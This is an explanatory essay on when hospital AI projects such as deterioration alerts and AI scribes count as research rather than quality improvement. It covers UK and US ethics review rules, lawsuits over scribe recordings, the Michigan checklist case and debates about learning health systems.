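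Asking permission for every retraining would be slow, so some regulators approve changes in advance. In 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA explicit power to do this. The manufacturer submits a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they pose. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its alert every year and release the new version without a new application if it catches at least 80% of deteriorating patients in every age group. The company needs fresh approval for any change outside the plan. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes don't count as substantial modifications if the developer planned and documented them at the first assessment.

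These approvals allow the company to sell the updated device, but they do not give it access to the records it needs for retraining. A British hospital would still need a legal basis for sharing them, and an American one would still have to comply with HIPAA.

### Is a system that keeps learning permanently under study?

Most medical AI is "locked", so the same input always gives the same output until the manufacturer releases a new version. An adaptive system keeps adjusting itself as it is used. It could benefit patients considerably, but it might also learn something false from earlier patients and apply it to later ones.

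There is a good argument that continual learning is research. If training the original model was research, continuing to train it on new patients' data should be too. A patient whose record improves the model gets no more benefit than a locked version would have given them. The manufacturer also gains an interest that may conflict with the patient's. It has a reason to encourage doctors to use the system on people with rare conditions, whose data are especially valuable, even if the system is of little use to those patients.

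The argument for calling monitoring research is much weaker when the learning stays local. An implant that learns to predict one person's epileptic seizures from that person's data is providing care. A hospital alert that learns only from the hospital's patients, to help later patients on the same wards, looks more like quality improvement. The argument is strongest when a company combines what copies of its system have learned at many hospitals and sells the result.

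Keeping the learning local has a drawback, though. In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) distinguish changes in one system over time from differences between copies in use at the same time. A hospital's alert may behave differently in June than it did in January, and differently from the same product across town. A nurse who changes jobs could misjudge how far to trust the new hospital's copy. Pooling the data would keep the copies alike, but the shared model may then suit the average hospital and serve some patients worse than before, including patients whose records helped to train it.

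If every use of an adaptive system counted as research, the study would never end. Ethics committees would have to keep reviewing it, and clinicians might have to seek consent every time they used an ordinary diagnostic tool. Committees could waive consent where the risk is low, but separating the learning from the treatment would usually be better. The hospital keeps using a locked version while a team trains the next one on past records, tests it silently and then decides whether to release it. Patients know which version staff are using, and any research has a beginning and an end. Updates arrive more slowly, but a ward rarely needs an alert that changes from hour to hour.

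### AI scribes and the reuse of recordings

The question of whether companies may reuse patient data is most pressing for AI scribes, because they record whole conversations, including things the doctor would never have written down. The recordings help people check the notes, but they are also valuable to a company that wants to improve its product.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* lets hospitals rely on implied consent when they use a scribe for a patient's individual care. Clinicians must still tell patients about the scribe at the start of the session, since most people would not yet expect a recording. If a patient refuses, the clinician cannot use it. A newer NHS England page, last edited on 4 June 2026, gives the same guidance.

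Once a professional has approved the summary, the hospital can delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. This exception is sensible because nobody can check a note for omissions without knowing what people said. But NHS England's sample wording for clinicians includes the promise that the recording "will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate", so a hospital that keeps recordings for audit needs to change that sentence. It should also limit who can listen, because the HRA's definition covers audit by the care team but not testing by the supplier's engineers.

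NHS England is stricter about product improvement. It says hospitals should ensure that the supplier does not use patient data "for purposes beyond the care of the individual". The guidance does not cover research or the training of new AI products, which it says have different requirements. The restriction on patient data would apply even if a supplier argued that improving an existing scribe is not training a new one. If a scribe keeps misunderstanding a regional accent, the hospital can report the errors and the supplier can record volunteers, but the supplier cannot use every consultation with a local patient as training material.

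American patients have taken similar complaints to court. None of the cases below has established that a company misused recordings, and no data protection regulator seems to have ruled on the question. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that a clinic had used a scribe made by Abridge to record his appointment without consent. He found out by reading his notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports a further allegation that the tool's notes falsely stated that patients had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. If that is true, the notes could not serve as evidence of consent.

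In April 2026, patients brought a similar proposed class action against two other Californian health systems, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports another suit, which relies on Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

The case closest to the question of reuse is a federal class action against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio, which WHIO's *Dayton Children’s Hospital faces lawsuit over AI recording tool* (2026) reported on 28 November. According to Van Alstin's *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (2026), the complaint alleges that Abridge received recordings of children's appointments and used them to improve its products, turning families' private disclosures into "raw materials". The lead plaintiff,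 a parent, says that nobody told the family about the recording tool. Other parents allegedly consented without learning about the training. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations and says its tools are secure and comply with HIPAA.

The second group of parents is the harder case, because agreeing to a recording that helps a doctor write notes is different from agreeing to help a company build software. Under HIPAA, a contractor such as Abridge would generally have to de-identify the recordings before using them for its own products. This is harder with audio than with written records, because people say names aloud and HIPAA counts voice prints as identifiers.

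The American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a Washington state judge found a patient had no right to a copy of the audio because it was administrative, much like a doctor's handwritten notes. The ruling does not decide whether a company may reuse recordings. In England, the UK GDPR gives patients a right to a copy of the audio for as long as the hospital holds it. If a patient asks for one, the hospital must pause any deletion, so the patient can compare the note with what the doctor said.

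## How do ethics committees and hospitals decide, and how consistent are they?

At each stage of a clinical AI project, someone has to decide whether the next piece of work is research. That person is often on the project team, and an ethics committee sees only the projects that a team has already classed as research.

### Who makes the decision

In the UK, the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), which replaced the committees' previous rules on 28 April, makes a project's sponsor, the organisation that takes overall responsibility for it, responsible for getting ethics approval when a study needs it. Committees are not expected to consider audits or service evaluations, and their members are not expected to advise on them. A team that is unsure whether its project is research therefore has to use the Health Research Authority (HRA)'s online decision tool or write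 to the HRA. The HRA's *proportionate review toolkit* begins with the tool's answer, and an applicant whose project is not research goes no further.

Some hospitals add their own check. At RDaSH, an NHS trust in northern England, the research team confirms that each proposed service evaluation fits the HRA's guidelines, registers it and reports it to the trust's board through the quality committee. This means someone outside the project checks whether it counts as service evaluation, although no ethics committee does.

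Not all research goes to an NHS committee either. Under the 2026 policy, a university can train a model without committee review if the hospital anonymises the records before handing them over. If the university's researchers see identifiable records and then anonymise them, they need a review. Interviews with nurses about an alert don't need one, because the policy exempts research that recruits only staff in their professional role.

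American institutions differ in how they decide whether a project counts as research. The University of Washington's *WORKSHEET Human Subjects Research Determination* lets researchers classify their own projects. In August 2025 the university added requirements for medical school research that involves AI. The Stanford review board's guide, *Quality Assurance/Quality Improvement (QA/QI)*, directs teams to a decision tool run by the hospital's improvement centre and offers a form for requesting a formal decision. The hospital's privacy office can authorise the use of records for quality improvement.

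AI governance groups usually don't decide whether a project is research. At the University of California, Davis, an oversight committee advised a scribe pilot on consent, privacy and responsible use, but a separate governance team decided that the pilot was not research. Such a group may know far more about software than a review board does. In *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence*, Makridis, Boese and colleagues (2023) note that boards often lack expertise in AI. They wrote extra questions for boards at the US Department of Veterans Affairs and report that reviewers found AI projects easier to assess with these questions. They also say that quality improvement projects, which go through other channels, need something similar.

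### What the checklists ask

The HRA's decision tool contains three questions, which *Community engagement and involvement in developing a community-based signposting tool* sets out:

1. Will the project randomise participants to different groups?
2. Does the protocol demand a change from accepted standards of care for any patient?
3. Did the team design the study to produce generalisable or transferable findings?

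That project, which developed a tool to direct people in mental distress to help, got three noes and so did not count as research.

For clinical AI, the second question is often the hardest. A silent test changes nobody's care, so the answer is no. The answer is arguable for an alert that prompts nurses to make their usual checks sooner, but an alert that lets them skip checks on low-risk patients clearly changes care. The question also refers to what a protocol demands, so a hospital that makes the same change without writing a protocol could read it literally and answer no, although the HRA almost certainly doesn't intend that.

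Stanford uses a longer comparison. Research starts from a hypothesis or a gap in knowledge and ends when there are enough data to answer a question. Quality improvement starts from a problem in a particular department and ends with a prompt change. Both involve systematic data collection, so collecting data carefully proves nothing either way. Stanford then lists features that make it more likely that an improvement project is also research:

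- The team randomises patients to increase confidence in the results, and not to share out a scarce resource fairly.
- It is testing something beyond current science and experience.
- Key researchers have no continuing commitment to improving local care.
- Feedback of the data is slow or ineffective, especially if the team delays it to avoid biasing the results.
- An outside research organisation with an interest in the results is paying.

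A silent test delays feedback by design, so it has one of these features even when a hospital is only checking a product it has bought. A pilot that the supplier pays for may have another. Stanford does not specify how many of the features are enough.

The two checklists can lead to opposite conclusions. Stanford's example of randomised quality improvement is a project to help patients take their medication. One group got a mobile phone and reminder calls, another got the calls alone, and staff watched the third group take their medicine. In England, that project would count as research under the HRA's first question.

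American checklists also differ from each other. A 2026 review, *Modernizing the Institutional Review Board Process for Implementation Science*, describes one institution where researchers tally the features on each side. The review warns that nobody has standardised these tools, that institutions could set different thresholds for sending a project to a board, and that a board may disagree with its own checklist's result.

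### Does planning to publish make a project research?

According to HHS, intent to publish does not by itself make a project research, and a project may be research even if nobody plans to publish it. Releasing performance data is also not research. For example, a hospital can publish its surgeons' infection rates to help patients choose between them, and an insurer can use such figures to pick preferred hospitals.

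HHS thinks that most quality improvement falls outside its rules, but its examples involve practices already known to work. One clinic uses a database to monitor radiation doses, which has been shown to reduce over-exposure. Another adopts a widely accepted test of older patients' mental capacity and audits whether staff use it. A hospital installing a new alert can't rely on those examples until it has comparable evidence that the alert works.

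Many journals will not publish original data unless an accredited board approved the project, according to Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013) in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*. Boards review projects only in advance, so a team that discovers something useful during routine improvement work cannot get approval afterward. *Lessons for non-VA care delivery systems* calls this a catch-22 that can prevent publication and harm patients' interests.

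The HRA raised the same problem with COPE, the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journal editors. British teams had been correctly told that they needed no ethics review, but an editor who disagreed could still reject their papers. COPE's *Guidance for Editors Research, Audit and Service Evaluations* advises editors to consider whether the benefits of the work outweigh its harms and how the investigators dealt with ethical issues. It also advises editors who are unsure about local rules to ask for a letter from the research ethics committee.

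That last suggestion works poorly in the UK, where the policy does not expect committee members to advise on work that isn't research. A team that might publish should instead save the decision tool's answer, or a letter from its research office, before it starts. Some teams will still seek a review they don't need because they fear an editor will refuse their paper without one. The prospect of publication therefore influences decisions, even though neither country's rules treat publication as decisive.

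### How far do committees agree on the same project?

The clearest way to measure consistency is to send the same project to many committees. Few studies seem to have done this with an AI project, and the best evidence here comes from a project about nursing.

Patel and colleagues followed a study in 14 American hospitals, in which 716 nurses on 41 units used pocket cards to record failures at work, such as problems that forced them to improvise. A coordinating centre in Texas sent every hospital the same protocol and template forms, and its own board had already approved the study with verbal consent. The centre invited the other hospitals to rely on that approval, but only one did.

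All 13 boards that reviewed the study for themselves approved it without changing the protocol, but their procedures differed, even though the project involved no contact with patients. Eleven used expedited review and two held full board meetings. Twelve required a signed consent form, although the Texas board had not.

This evidence is limited because the coordinating centre presented the work as research from the start, so the boards never had to decide whether it was quality improvement. The ready-made forms probably also made the boards' responses more alike. A deterioration alert gives boards more to disagree about, including the evidence for the software and the risk that nurses will rely on it.

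Decisions vary more across different projects, partly because the projects themselves differ. *Midline vs Peripherally Inserted Central Catheter for Outpatient Parenteral Antimicrobial Therapy* used data from an insurer-funded programme of 69 Michigan hospitals, and the University of Michigan's board classed the study as "not regulated". *The impact of the CERTAIN clinical decision support tool* analyses a study of 34 intensive care units in 15 countries. Its investigators called it quality improvement, but it had ethics approval at every centre and consent from every participant. Dutch investigators planned to randomise whole intensive care units to receive feedback on their performance, and their board required neither formal approval nor patients' consent, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of a tailored multifaceted performance feedback intervention*.

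For AI, most of the evidence comes from boards' decisions about different projects. American boards have classed some silent tests as exempt research and others as quality improvement. They have also classed some interviews about scribes as research and others as quality improvement. These decisions suggest inconsistency, but they can't show how often two boards would disagree about the same project.

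### The Michigan checklist

The classic dispute over this boundary concerned a hospital safety programme that involved no software. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and his colleagues worked with intensive care units across Michigan to prevent bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins. As part of the programme, staff used a checklist of five practices already linked to infection control, such as hand hygiene.

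*An intervention to decrease catheter-related bloodstream infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported results from 103 intensive care units. The median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero within three months, and the mean fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The study had no control group, so it could not prove that the programme caused the fall. *Explaining Matching Michigan* concludes from later controlled studies that the effect was probably real. In one randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend.

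#### Why the US office intervened

The Johns Hopkins review board had exempted the project because the investigators recorded information in a form that did not identify patients. After the results appeared, someone complained anonymously to the Office for Human Research Protections, the part of HHS that enforces the Common Rule. *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* recounts that the office found the exemption was a mistake. The office concluded that every participating hospital should have had the project reviewed, and that staff and patients, or the patients' representatives, should have consented. Collection of follow-up data stopped.

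In a January 2008 statement quoted in Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*, the office said the project was research because its purpose was "to find out whether that intervention" reduced infections. The office added that it had never forbidden hospitals to use the checklist. Hospitals could ask staff to follow it, but the research rules applied if they studied whether it worked.

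Many doctors were appalled. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who had publicised the case in *The New York Times*, told *American Medical News* (2008) that quality improvement already faced enough hurdles without "new bureaucracies". The physician Robert Wachter told *The Hospitalist* that it "defies common sense" to protect patients from a checklist as if it were a new device or a potentially toxic drug. Meanwhile, another HHS agency, which had funded the project's first phase, had added the published results to its list of classic papers.

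#### What the office changed its mind about

The office closed the case on 14 February 2008. In its letter to the Michigan hospital association, the Office for Human Research Protections (2008) accepted that the hospitals were now using the checklist solely for clinical care and that Johns Hopkins received only de-identified data, so data collection could continue without a review board. Its acting director, Ivor Pritchard, said in *OHRP Concludes Case Regarding Johns Hopkins University Research on Hospital Infections* (2008) that the regulations "should not have inhibited this activity".

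This was only a partial reversal. The office still classed the first phase as research, and the hospital association accepted that it had been wrong to call it quality improvement. But the office, which had earlier faulted the project for not obtaining consent, now wrote that a board could probably have waived consent and used expedited review.

If the Johns Hopkins board had done that at the start, patients would have received the same care and signed no extra forms. The dispute was therefore mostly about a decision that a board had not made, and both sides used language somewhat too strong for such a modest failing. The practical burden was getting approval for more than a hundred units. HHS allows institutions to agree to rely on a single board, but in Patel and colleagues' study only one of 14 hospitals accepted such an offer.

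The case is relevant to AI because the project's classification changed while the work on the wards stayed much the same. Nurses followed the checklist and hospitals counted infections both before and after the office's decision. By 2008 the practices were proven and standard, and the federal funding had ended. A deterioration alert could follow the same path, starting as the subject of research and becoming an accepted tool that a hospital only audits.

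### A scribe pilot without committee review

Wright, Seaters and DeLemos (2026), in *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology*, describe a pilot at UC Davis that did not go before a review board. From June to August 2025, 15 nurse practitioners and physician assistants in primary care tried Abridge's AI scribe. The health system's doctors already had it, but these staff belonged to unions with a legal right to negotiate over changes to their working conditions.

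The group used the scribe in 5,403 of 8,100 patient visits. They averaged 6 minutes writing each note and completed 90% of visit records the same day, compared with 14 minutes and 72% among 98 colleagues without the scribe. The unions then agreed to a wider rollout.

Wright and colleagues give several reasons for not seeking review:

- The health system does not require it for projects whose sole purpose is to evaluate, improve or maintain a local service.
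- The aim was to assess the effect on work and address the unions' concerns, not to obtain generalisable knowledge.
- An earlier pilot with doctors had gone ahead without review.
- Staff could choose whether to take part.
- The team recruited no patients for research and did not change care beyond the way staff wrote notes.
- It analysed routine operational data after removing identifying details.

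The first two reasons matter most because they concern the project's purpose. The precedent is a weak reason, since the earlier decision could also have been wrong. The remaining reasons suggest that the risk was low, but low-risk work can still be research.

Even so, the classification is sound. In Michigan, a team used federal money and statistical models to test whether a clinical programme prevented infections, whereas UC Davis made a descriptive comparison to help its own unions decide about a tool. The comparison was also too weak to support general claims. Everyone in the pilot worked in primary care, while the other group worked in paediatrics, women's health and various medical and surgical specialties, so nobody can tell how much of the eight-minute difference was due to the scribe.

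Two features of the process are less reassuring. The lawyers, physician leaders and managers who made the decision were also running the pilot. Wright and colleagues also offer other organisations "a potentially scalable framework" for introducing scribes, though they acknowledge that their results have limited generalisability. A stricter reviewer could have asked when they first had that aim.

The unions provided some of the scrutiny that a committee might have given. The health system keeps the recordings for 30 days, and the unions asked whether managers would use them to watch or discipline staff. The health system promised not to use them to monitor employees, except when it learned of policy violations or misuse. Patients had to agree to each recording but had no comparable representatives in the negotiations.

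### Do teams choose the label to avoid review?

Critics suspect that some hospitals make projects less rigorous to keep them away from a review board. In *Gray Zone Remains Between Clinical Research and Quality Improvement Efforts* (2017), Joshua Rolnick, a doctor and lawyer at the University of Pennsylvania, said that hospitals may be tempted to do this and that uncertainty about the rules discourages methods such as randomisation. He and his colleagues describe an "inverse relationship" in which careful evaluations get ethical oversight and careless ones get little or none.

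Rolnick also questions whether randomisation is a good sign that a project is research. Randomising helps a team establish whether the alert caused an improvement on its own wards, but it does not make those wards more representative of others, and a strict protocol can make the results harder to apply elsewhere. He is right, although a team that takes the trouble to randomise may well hope to convince outsiders.

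His account shows that teams have a motive, but not how often they act on it. UC Davis published its reasons and followed its own policy, so its weak comparison is not evidence of evasion. It wanted an answer that would satisfy the unions and got one with little effort. In the UK, *Service evaluation* argues that projects labelled service evaluation get too little ethical oversight, even when the label is correct.

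The usual reply is that review delays safe local work. One evaluation of improved depression care at the US Department of Veterans Affairs required 160 reports to several boards. In the nursing study, hospitals took an average of 45 working days to submit their applications, 14 more to get approval and another 30 to start. Two hospitals had delayed for unrelated reasons, and without them the average time to submission was 33 days.

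The boards therefore caused a fairly small part of that delay. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and conflicting interpretations of the rules may explain the slow submissions. If so, clearer rules would save more time than a broader exemption and make it harder to choose a label for convenience. Even so, 14 working days is a long time to wait for permission to change the wording of an alert.

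A hospital can have someone outside the project confirm its classification, as RDaSH does, which reduces the temptation without sending every project to an ethics committee. Rolnick suggests that the committees overseeing clinical decision support could advise teams on classification, since they already know the software. Such a committee could consider risk as well as purpose. *A risk screening tool for ethical appraisal of evidence-generating initiatives* describes Public Health Ontario's 20-item questionnaire, which is meant for projects whether or not they count as research and covers topics such as consent, privacy and commercial interests.

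### The HRA's plan to define AI research

The Health Research Authority (HRA) has accepted that its current guidance does not serve AI teams well enough. It published a plan on 28 May at the request of three cabinet ministers (HRA, *New two-year plan to support safe use of AI*, 2026). The first priority is to make clear when AI development, evaluation and implementation are research.

The Health Research Authority will revise the decision tool and its underlying guidance between 2026 and 2028. It intends to consult the tool's users, test the new version with them and run a pilot before the full launch. It will also publicise how far teams can rely on the tool's answer, which should help hospitals whose journals or partners ask for more than that answer. Members of ethics committees and the Confidentiality Advisory Group will get training so that they review AI studies more consistently.

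The design agency Studio 24 helped the HRA create an earlier decision tool for AI applicants, with funding from the NHSX AI Lab.

The revised tool does not seem to have appeared yet, as the Health Research Authority's *News and updates* (2026) lists no launch between 15 September and 24 November. That is unsurprising six months into a two-year plan, but hospitals must meanwhile fit their alerts to the three existing questions. The most useful addition to the tool would be an explanation of what "accepted standards" means for software that advises staff without dictating treatment. Worked examples would also help, because teams seldom struggle with the abstract definition of research.

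### One alert, four changes

Suppose a hospital buys a deterioration alert that regulators have authorised for this use and that has worked well elsewhere. After completing its silent test, the hospital switches the alert on in all twelve wards. Nurses keep their usual schedule of observations and make an extra check when the alert fires. The care team measures how quickly nurses respond and counts the collapses the alert misses, and the results stay in the hospital.

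In England this is service improvement, with an audit by the care team. In the US it is quality improvement, and HIPAA treats it as health care operations. The table changes one fact at a time.

| Change | England | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital picks six wards at random and compares collapses | Becomes research | Can remain quality improvement under the Common Rule, but FDA rules may require a review board |
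| A second hospital joins | No change if each hospital checks its own service; research if they pool records to learn how such alerts perform | No change if each hospital checks its own service; research if they pool records to learn how such alerts perform |
| The supplier gets the log to improve its product | The hospital's audit does not change; the supplier's work is very likely research | The hospital's project does not change; the supplier's work is often research, but may fall outside the Common Rule |
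| The team plans to publish | No change | No change |

The two countries differ most over random allocation. It means the English hospital needs HRA approval and normally an ethics committee's opinion, while an American board could accept the project as quality improvement, as NYU's did with its randomised projects. But the FDA's requirements for board review may apply anyway, because comparing collapses with and without the alert tests the device's effectiveness. The reason for randomising can matter too. If the hospital can afford the alert on only six wards and draws lots to be fair, Stanford would not count that as a sign of research, though an English hospital should still ask the HRA.

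Adding a second hospital does not by itself make a project research. HHS's example of quality improvement involves a group of affiliated hospitals. The classification depends on the question the hospitals are trying to answer together. Two hospitals can compare their response times against the same standard without doing research, but if they combine their records to find out which patients such alerts miss, both countries would probably call it research.

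Involving a company changes who may see the records. If the company only maintains the software on the hospital's instructions, the project's classification stays the same. If the company wants to use the log to train the next version of its software, the hospital needs a separate legal basis for sharing the records, as it would for any other training project.

Planning to publish doesn't change either answer if the purpose and methods stay the same. If the team adds a control group or more hospitals to make the results more convincing for publication, it should classify the project again before collecting the new data.

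## Should the line between care and research be kept?

Six American doctors and bioethicists argued in 2013 that calling an activity "research" is a poor way to decide whether it needs ethical review. They were writing about the *learning health system*, a health service that routinely studies its own care and changes its practice based on what it finds. A hospital that uses AI already works a little like this, since it may train a model on data from last year's patients, use it on this year's, and then retrain it on the results.

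*Gathering speed and countering tensions in the rapid learning health system* (Reid and Greene, 2023) dates the idea of a learning health system to 2007. It reports that health research is still largely disconnected from health services, partly because of short-lived funding, messy data and ethics review. A research committee normally approves a fixed protocol and then each amendment to it, but a learning health system keeps adjusting what it does.

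### The case against the line

The six published two papers in The Hastings Center's *Ethical Oversight of Learning Health Care Systems*. Nancy Kass led one and Ruth Faden the other. The group included Peter Pronovost, who had run the Michigan infection project, and Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher who had helped write the Belmont Report. The Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013) called one of the authors "the main architect of the current ethical framework", so the criticism came partly from someone who had shaped that framework.

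Kass and colleagues took five features that people use to distinguish research from care, and argued that none of them does so reliably.

The most important feature used to distinguish research from care is the aim of producing generalisable knowledge. In a learning health system, staff record measurements both to treat patients and to study later, so this aim is present throughout ordinary care. Kass and colleagues' best example is children's cancer treatment, where nearly every patient joins a trial and doctors regard joining as the standard of care. They add that knowledge can be more or less generalisable. A surgeon's complication rate may apply only to that surgeon's future patients, while other findings apply to everyone with a disease.

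The Common Rule's definition of research also requires a "systematic investigation". But American hospitals have to collect data systematically to keep their accreditation, so the definition depends on the word "investigation", which is nearly a synonym for "research".

Kass and colleagues question the common assumption that research is riskier than care and less likely to help the patient. They cite reviews which found that patients in trials did no worse than other patients, and an estimate by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, that more than half of the treatments in use lack adequate evidence. One treatment for breast cancer combined very high doses of chemotherapy with a bone marrow transplant. About 40,000 women got access to it outside research and only 1,000 joined the trial, which found that it was no better than standard treatment and did considerable harm.

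Research can also impose burdens that a patient's treatment does not require, such as an extra blood test. Kass and colleagues reply that ordinary care is full of unnecessary tests and repeated visits. *When clinical care is like research* adds that hospitals train clinicians and arrange schedules in ways that burden current patients for the benefit of all patients.

The last feature is the protocol, which may determine a treatment that a doctor would otherwise have chosen for the individual patient. But insurers and hospital drug lists also restrict doctors' choices, and a patient's treatment can depend more on where they live than on their health. Some trials also let patients switch treatments. In an American study of back pain, 17% of patients assigned to treatment without surgery chose to have an operation.

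The replies about risk and burden are weaker than they seem. Review boards had approved the trials in the risk comparisons and could have rejected the most dangerous proposals, so the good results may be partly due to the oversight that Kass and colleagues want to rethink. The burdens also differ, because an extra blood test in a trial is planned, whereas an unnecessary scan in ordinary care is a mistake.

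It is harder to answer their complaint that the rules overprotect patients from harmless studies of records and underprotect them from unproven treatments in ordinary care. The rules treat AI in much the same way, since a hospital that tests a new alert on half its wards faces more review than one that switches it on everywhere.

### Seven obligations and the patient's duty to contribute

Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013), in *An ethics framework for a learning health care system*, propose to assess every "learning activity" in the same way, whatever its label. They mean any activity that delivers care or uses patients' information with the aim of learning how to improve care. They list seven obligations:

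1. Respect the rights and dignity of patients.
2. Respect the judgement of clinicians.
3. Provide optimal care to each patient.
4. Avoid imposing nonclinical risks and burdens on patients, such as a loss of privacy.
5. Address unjust inequalities in health and care.
6. Conduct continuous learning that improves care.
7. Contribute to the common purpose of improving care.

The first six fall on professionals, health services and the organisations that pay for care. The seventh falls on patients and departs most from earlier research ethics, which treats taking part as a favour.

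Faden and colleagues give two reasons for this duty. First, everyone has an interest in good and affordable care, which health services can't provide without information from nearly everyone. Second, each patient benefits from what doctors learned from earlier patients, and so owes a similar contribution to later ones. Paying fees or taxes doesn't fulfill the duty, because money can't replace the information.

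The duty would probably require patients to let the health service review their de-identified records, include them in a disease registry or interview them about their care, if the data were secure and the work was likely to improve care. It would not require them to join a randomised trial of an experimental device, which would need their informed consent. By the same reasoning, a patient might have a duty to let a hospital use de-identified records in a silent test, but not to accept an unproven alert.

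The argument from reciprocity is strongest when patients share in the benefits, so a company's secrecy weakens both that argument and the case for training on records without consent. Faden and colleagues also make participation in learning a condition of being a patient in a learning health system, which is a lot to ask of someone whose only nearby hospital belongs to one.

The framework doesn't rank the seven obligations, so two hospitals could weigh the same project differently. University of Michigan slides on the framework give a rule of thumb that the more an activity compromises the first four obligations, the more oversight and patient authorisation it needs.

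### What the defenders want to protect

*Ethical issues in pragmatic randomized controlled trials*, a review of the literature on trials in ordinary care settings, found that most authors were critical of the distinction between research and practice.

Brody and Miller (2013), in *The Research-Clinical Practice Distinction, Learning Health Systems, and Relationships*, support learning health systems and agree that unnecessary regulation should not hold them back. But they think abandoning the distinction repeats errors made before the Belmont Report. They say Kass, Faden and their co-authors did not address the relationship between the two people involved.

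A doctor is supposed to recommend whatever is best for the patient, while an investigator also has to think about the study. *Research Participant Bill of Rights* gives the example of a lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from around the spinal cord. Only diagnosis or treatment can justify the procedure in ordinary care, but an important scientific question may be enough in research.

Kass and colleagues could reply that in a learning health system the same person has both aims. In *Pragmatic Clinical Research, Informed Consent, and Clinical Equipoise*, Jansen asks which aim takes precedence when the two conflict, and calls that aim the "orienting purpose". If the early results of a ward comparison favour an alert, a hospital that puts care first would immediately switch it on everywhere, while one that puts research first would finish the comparison.

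This is a better test than asking whether a project has any research aim, because it shows when a patient could lose out. But a team may not know what it would do, or may give whichever answer avoids review. A committee can prevent this problem in a trial by requiring a stopping rule.

#### What patients believe

The defenders also worry about the *therapeutic misconception*, a patient's mistaken belief that study procedures are chosen for their own good. Jansen points out that investigators have little incentive to correct it, because a frank explanation makes recruitment harder. A patient in a trial of an AI tool could easily make this mistake by assuming that a doctor chose the tool for them when it was assigned at random.

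Research codes often recommend that someone other than the treating doctor recruit patients. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* notes that some patients would rather hear about a trial from their own doctor, who knows their history. *When Is It Ethical for Physician-Investigators to Seek Consent From Their Own Patients?* concludes that recruitment by the treating doctor becomes more acceptable as a study gets closer to usual care. That suggests a sliding scale within research, which defenders of the line between care and research can accept without abandoning it.

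#### Who checks the work

In the US, classifying a project as research also brings in a reviewer from outside the project. The country adopted this system in the 1970s after scandals in which relying on doctors' integrity had failed. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, for example, doctors studied Black men who believed they were getting treatment.

Faden and colleagues want to keep independent review, but they leave others to work out what should trigger it. This gap is serious because a hospital that stops using the research label before it has a replacement may end up with no outside review.

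#### The defenders are not against combining the two

In 2011, Emily Largent, Steven Joffe and Franklin Miller asked whether research and care could be ethically integrated. In their paper's abstract, they reject the assumption that integration must sacrifice today's patients to future ones, and say that it could improve care for everyone. Two years later, Miller and Brody defended the distinction between research and care. The two positions are compatible, since a clinic can treat and study the same patient and still be clear about whether each decision is made for care or for research.

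### What the SUPPORT trial shows about each side

Within weeks of the Hastings papers, a dispute broke out over SUPPORT, a trial that had compared two versions of ordinary care. It enrolled 1,316 infants born in the US between 24 and 27 weeks of pregnancy. Too much oxygen can damage a premature baby's eyes, and too little can injure the brain or kill. Many hospitals kept the oxygen saturation of the blood between 85% and 95%. The trial randomly assigned infants to the lower end of that range (85% to 89%) or the higher end (91% to 95%). The researchers altered the monitors so that staff could not tell which group a baby was in.

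| Outcome | Lower oxygen | Higher oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Died before leaving hospital | 19.9% | 16.2% |
| Severe eye disease among survivors | 8.6% | 17.9% |

In March 2013 the Office for Human Research Protections, which had earlier intervened in Michigan, criticised the consent forms for not explaining the foreseeable risks, including blindness and death. The form at the lead hospital, in Alabama, had told parents that the study would not predictably increase the risk to their baby because all of the treatments were standard care.

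In a letter quoted in Bioethics Today's *Randomized Trials are Deeply Offensive*, the office wrote that doctors must do what they think best for each patient, even when uncertain, but that researchers "do not have that same obligation". Brody and Miller make the same argument about loyalty.

The trial's defenders answered that both ranges were within usual care and that nobody had known which was better. The ethicist Arthur Caplan also disagreed with the office about how much risk the researchers had to disclose, according to the Society for Menstrual Cycle Research. The Bioethics Today article suggests that accusations of disloyalty come partly from people's dislike of the idea that doctors don't know what is best.

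The defence responds well to the charge that the researchers knowingly gave some babies worse care, but poorly to the complaint about the consent forms. Outside the trial, a doctor might have aimed for 90% and adjusted the target as the baby's condition changed, whereas the trial randomly assigned each baby to one end of the range. The researchers counted deaths and cases of eye disease because they thought the assignment might affect both, and most parents would want to know that before agreeing.

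But the research label had not protected those parents, even though nobody doubted that SUPPORT was research and review boards had approved the forms. The trial is therefore a reason to keep telling patients when research affects their treatment, and not to assume that the label guarantees a careful review.

The dispute was also narrower than it sounded. Jerry Menikoff, the director of the office, wrote in his commentary for the Hastings report, *The Unbelievable Rightness of Being in Clinical Trials* (2013), that much of what Faden and colleagues proposed "squarely meshes" with the government's own ideas for reform.

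### Should review depend on added risk?

Joffe and others later argued for replacing the label with a test of *incremental risk*, the risk that a project adds to what patients would face anyway (Asch, Joffe and colleagues, 2020, *Rethinking ethical oversight in the era of the learning health system*).

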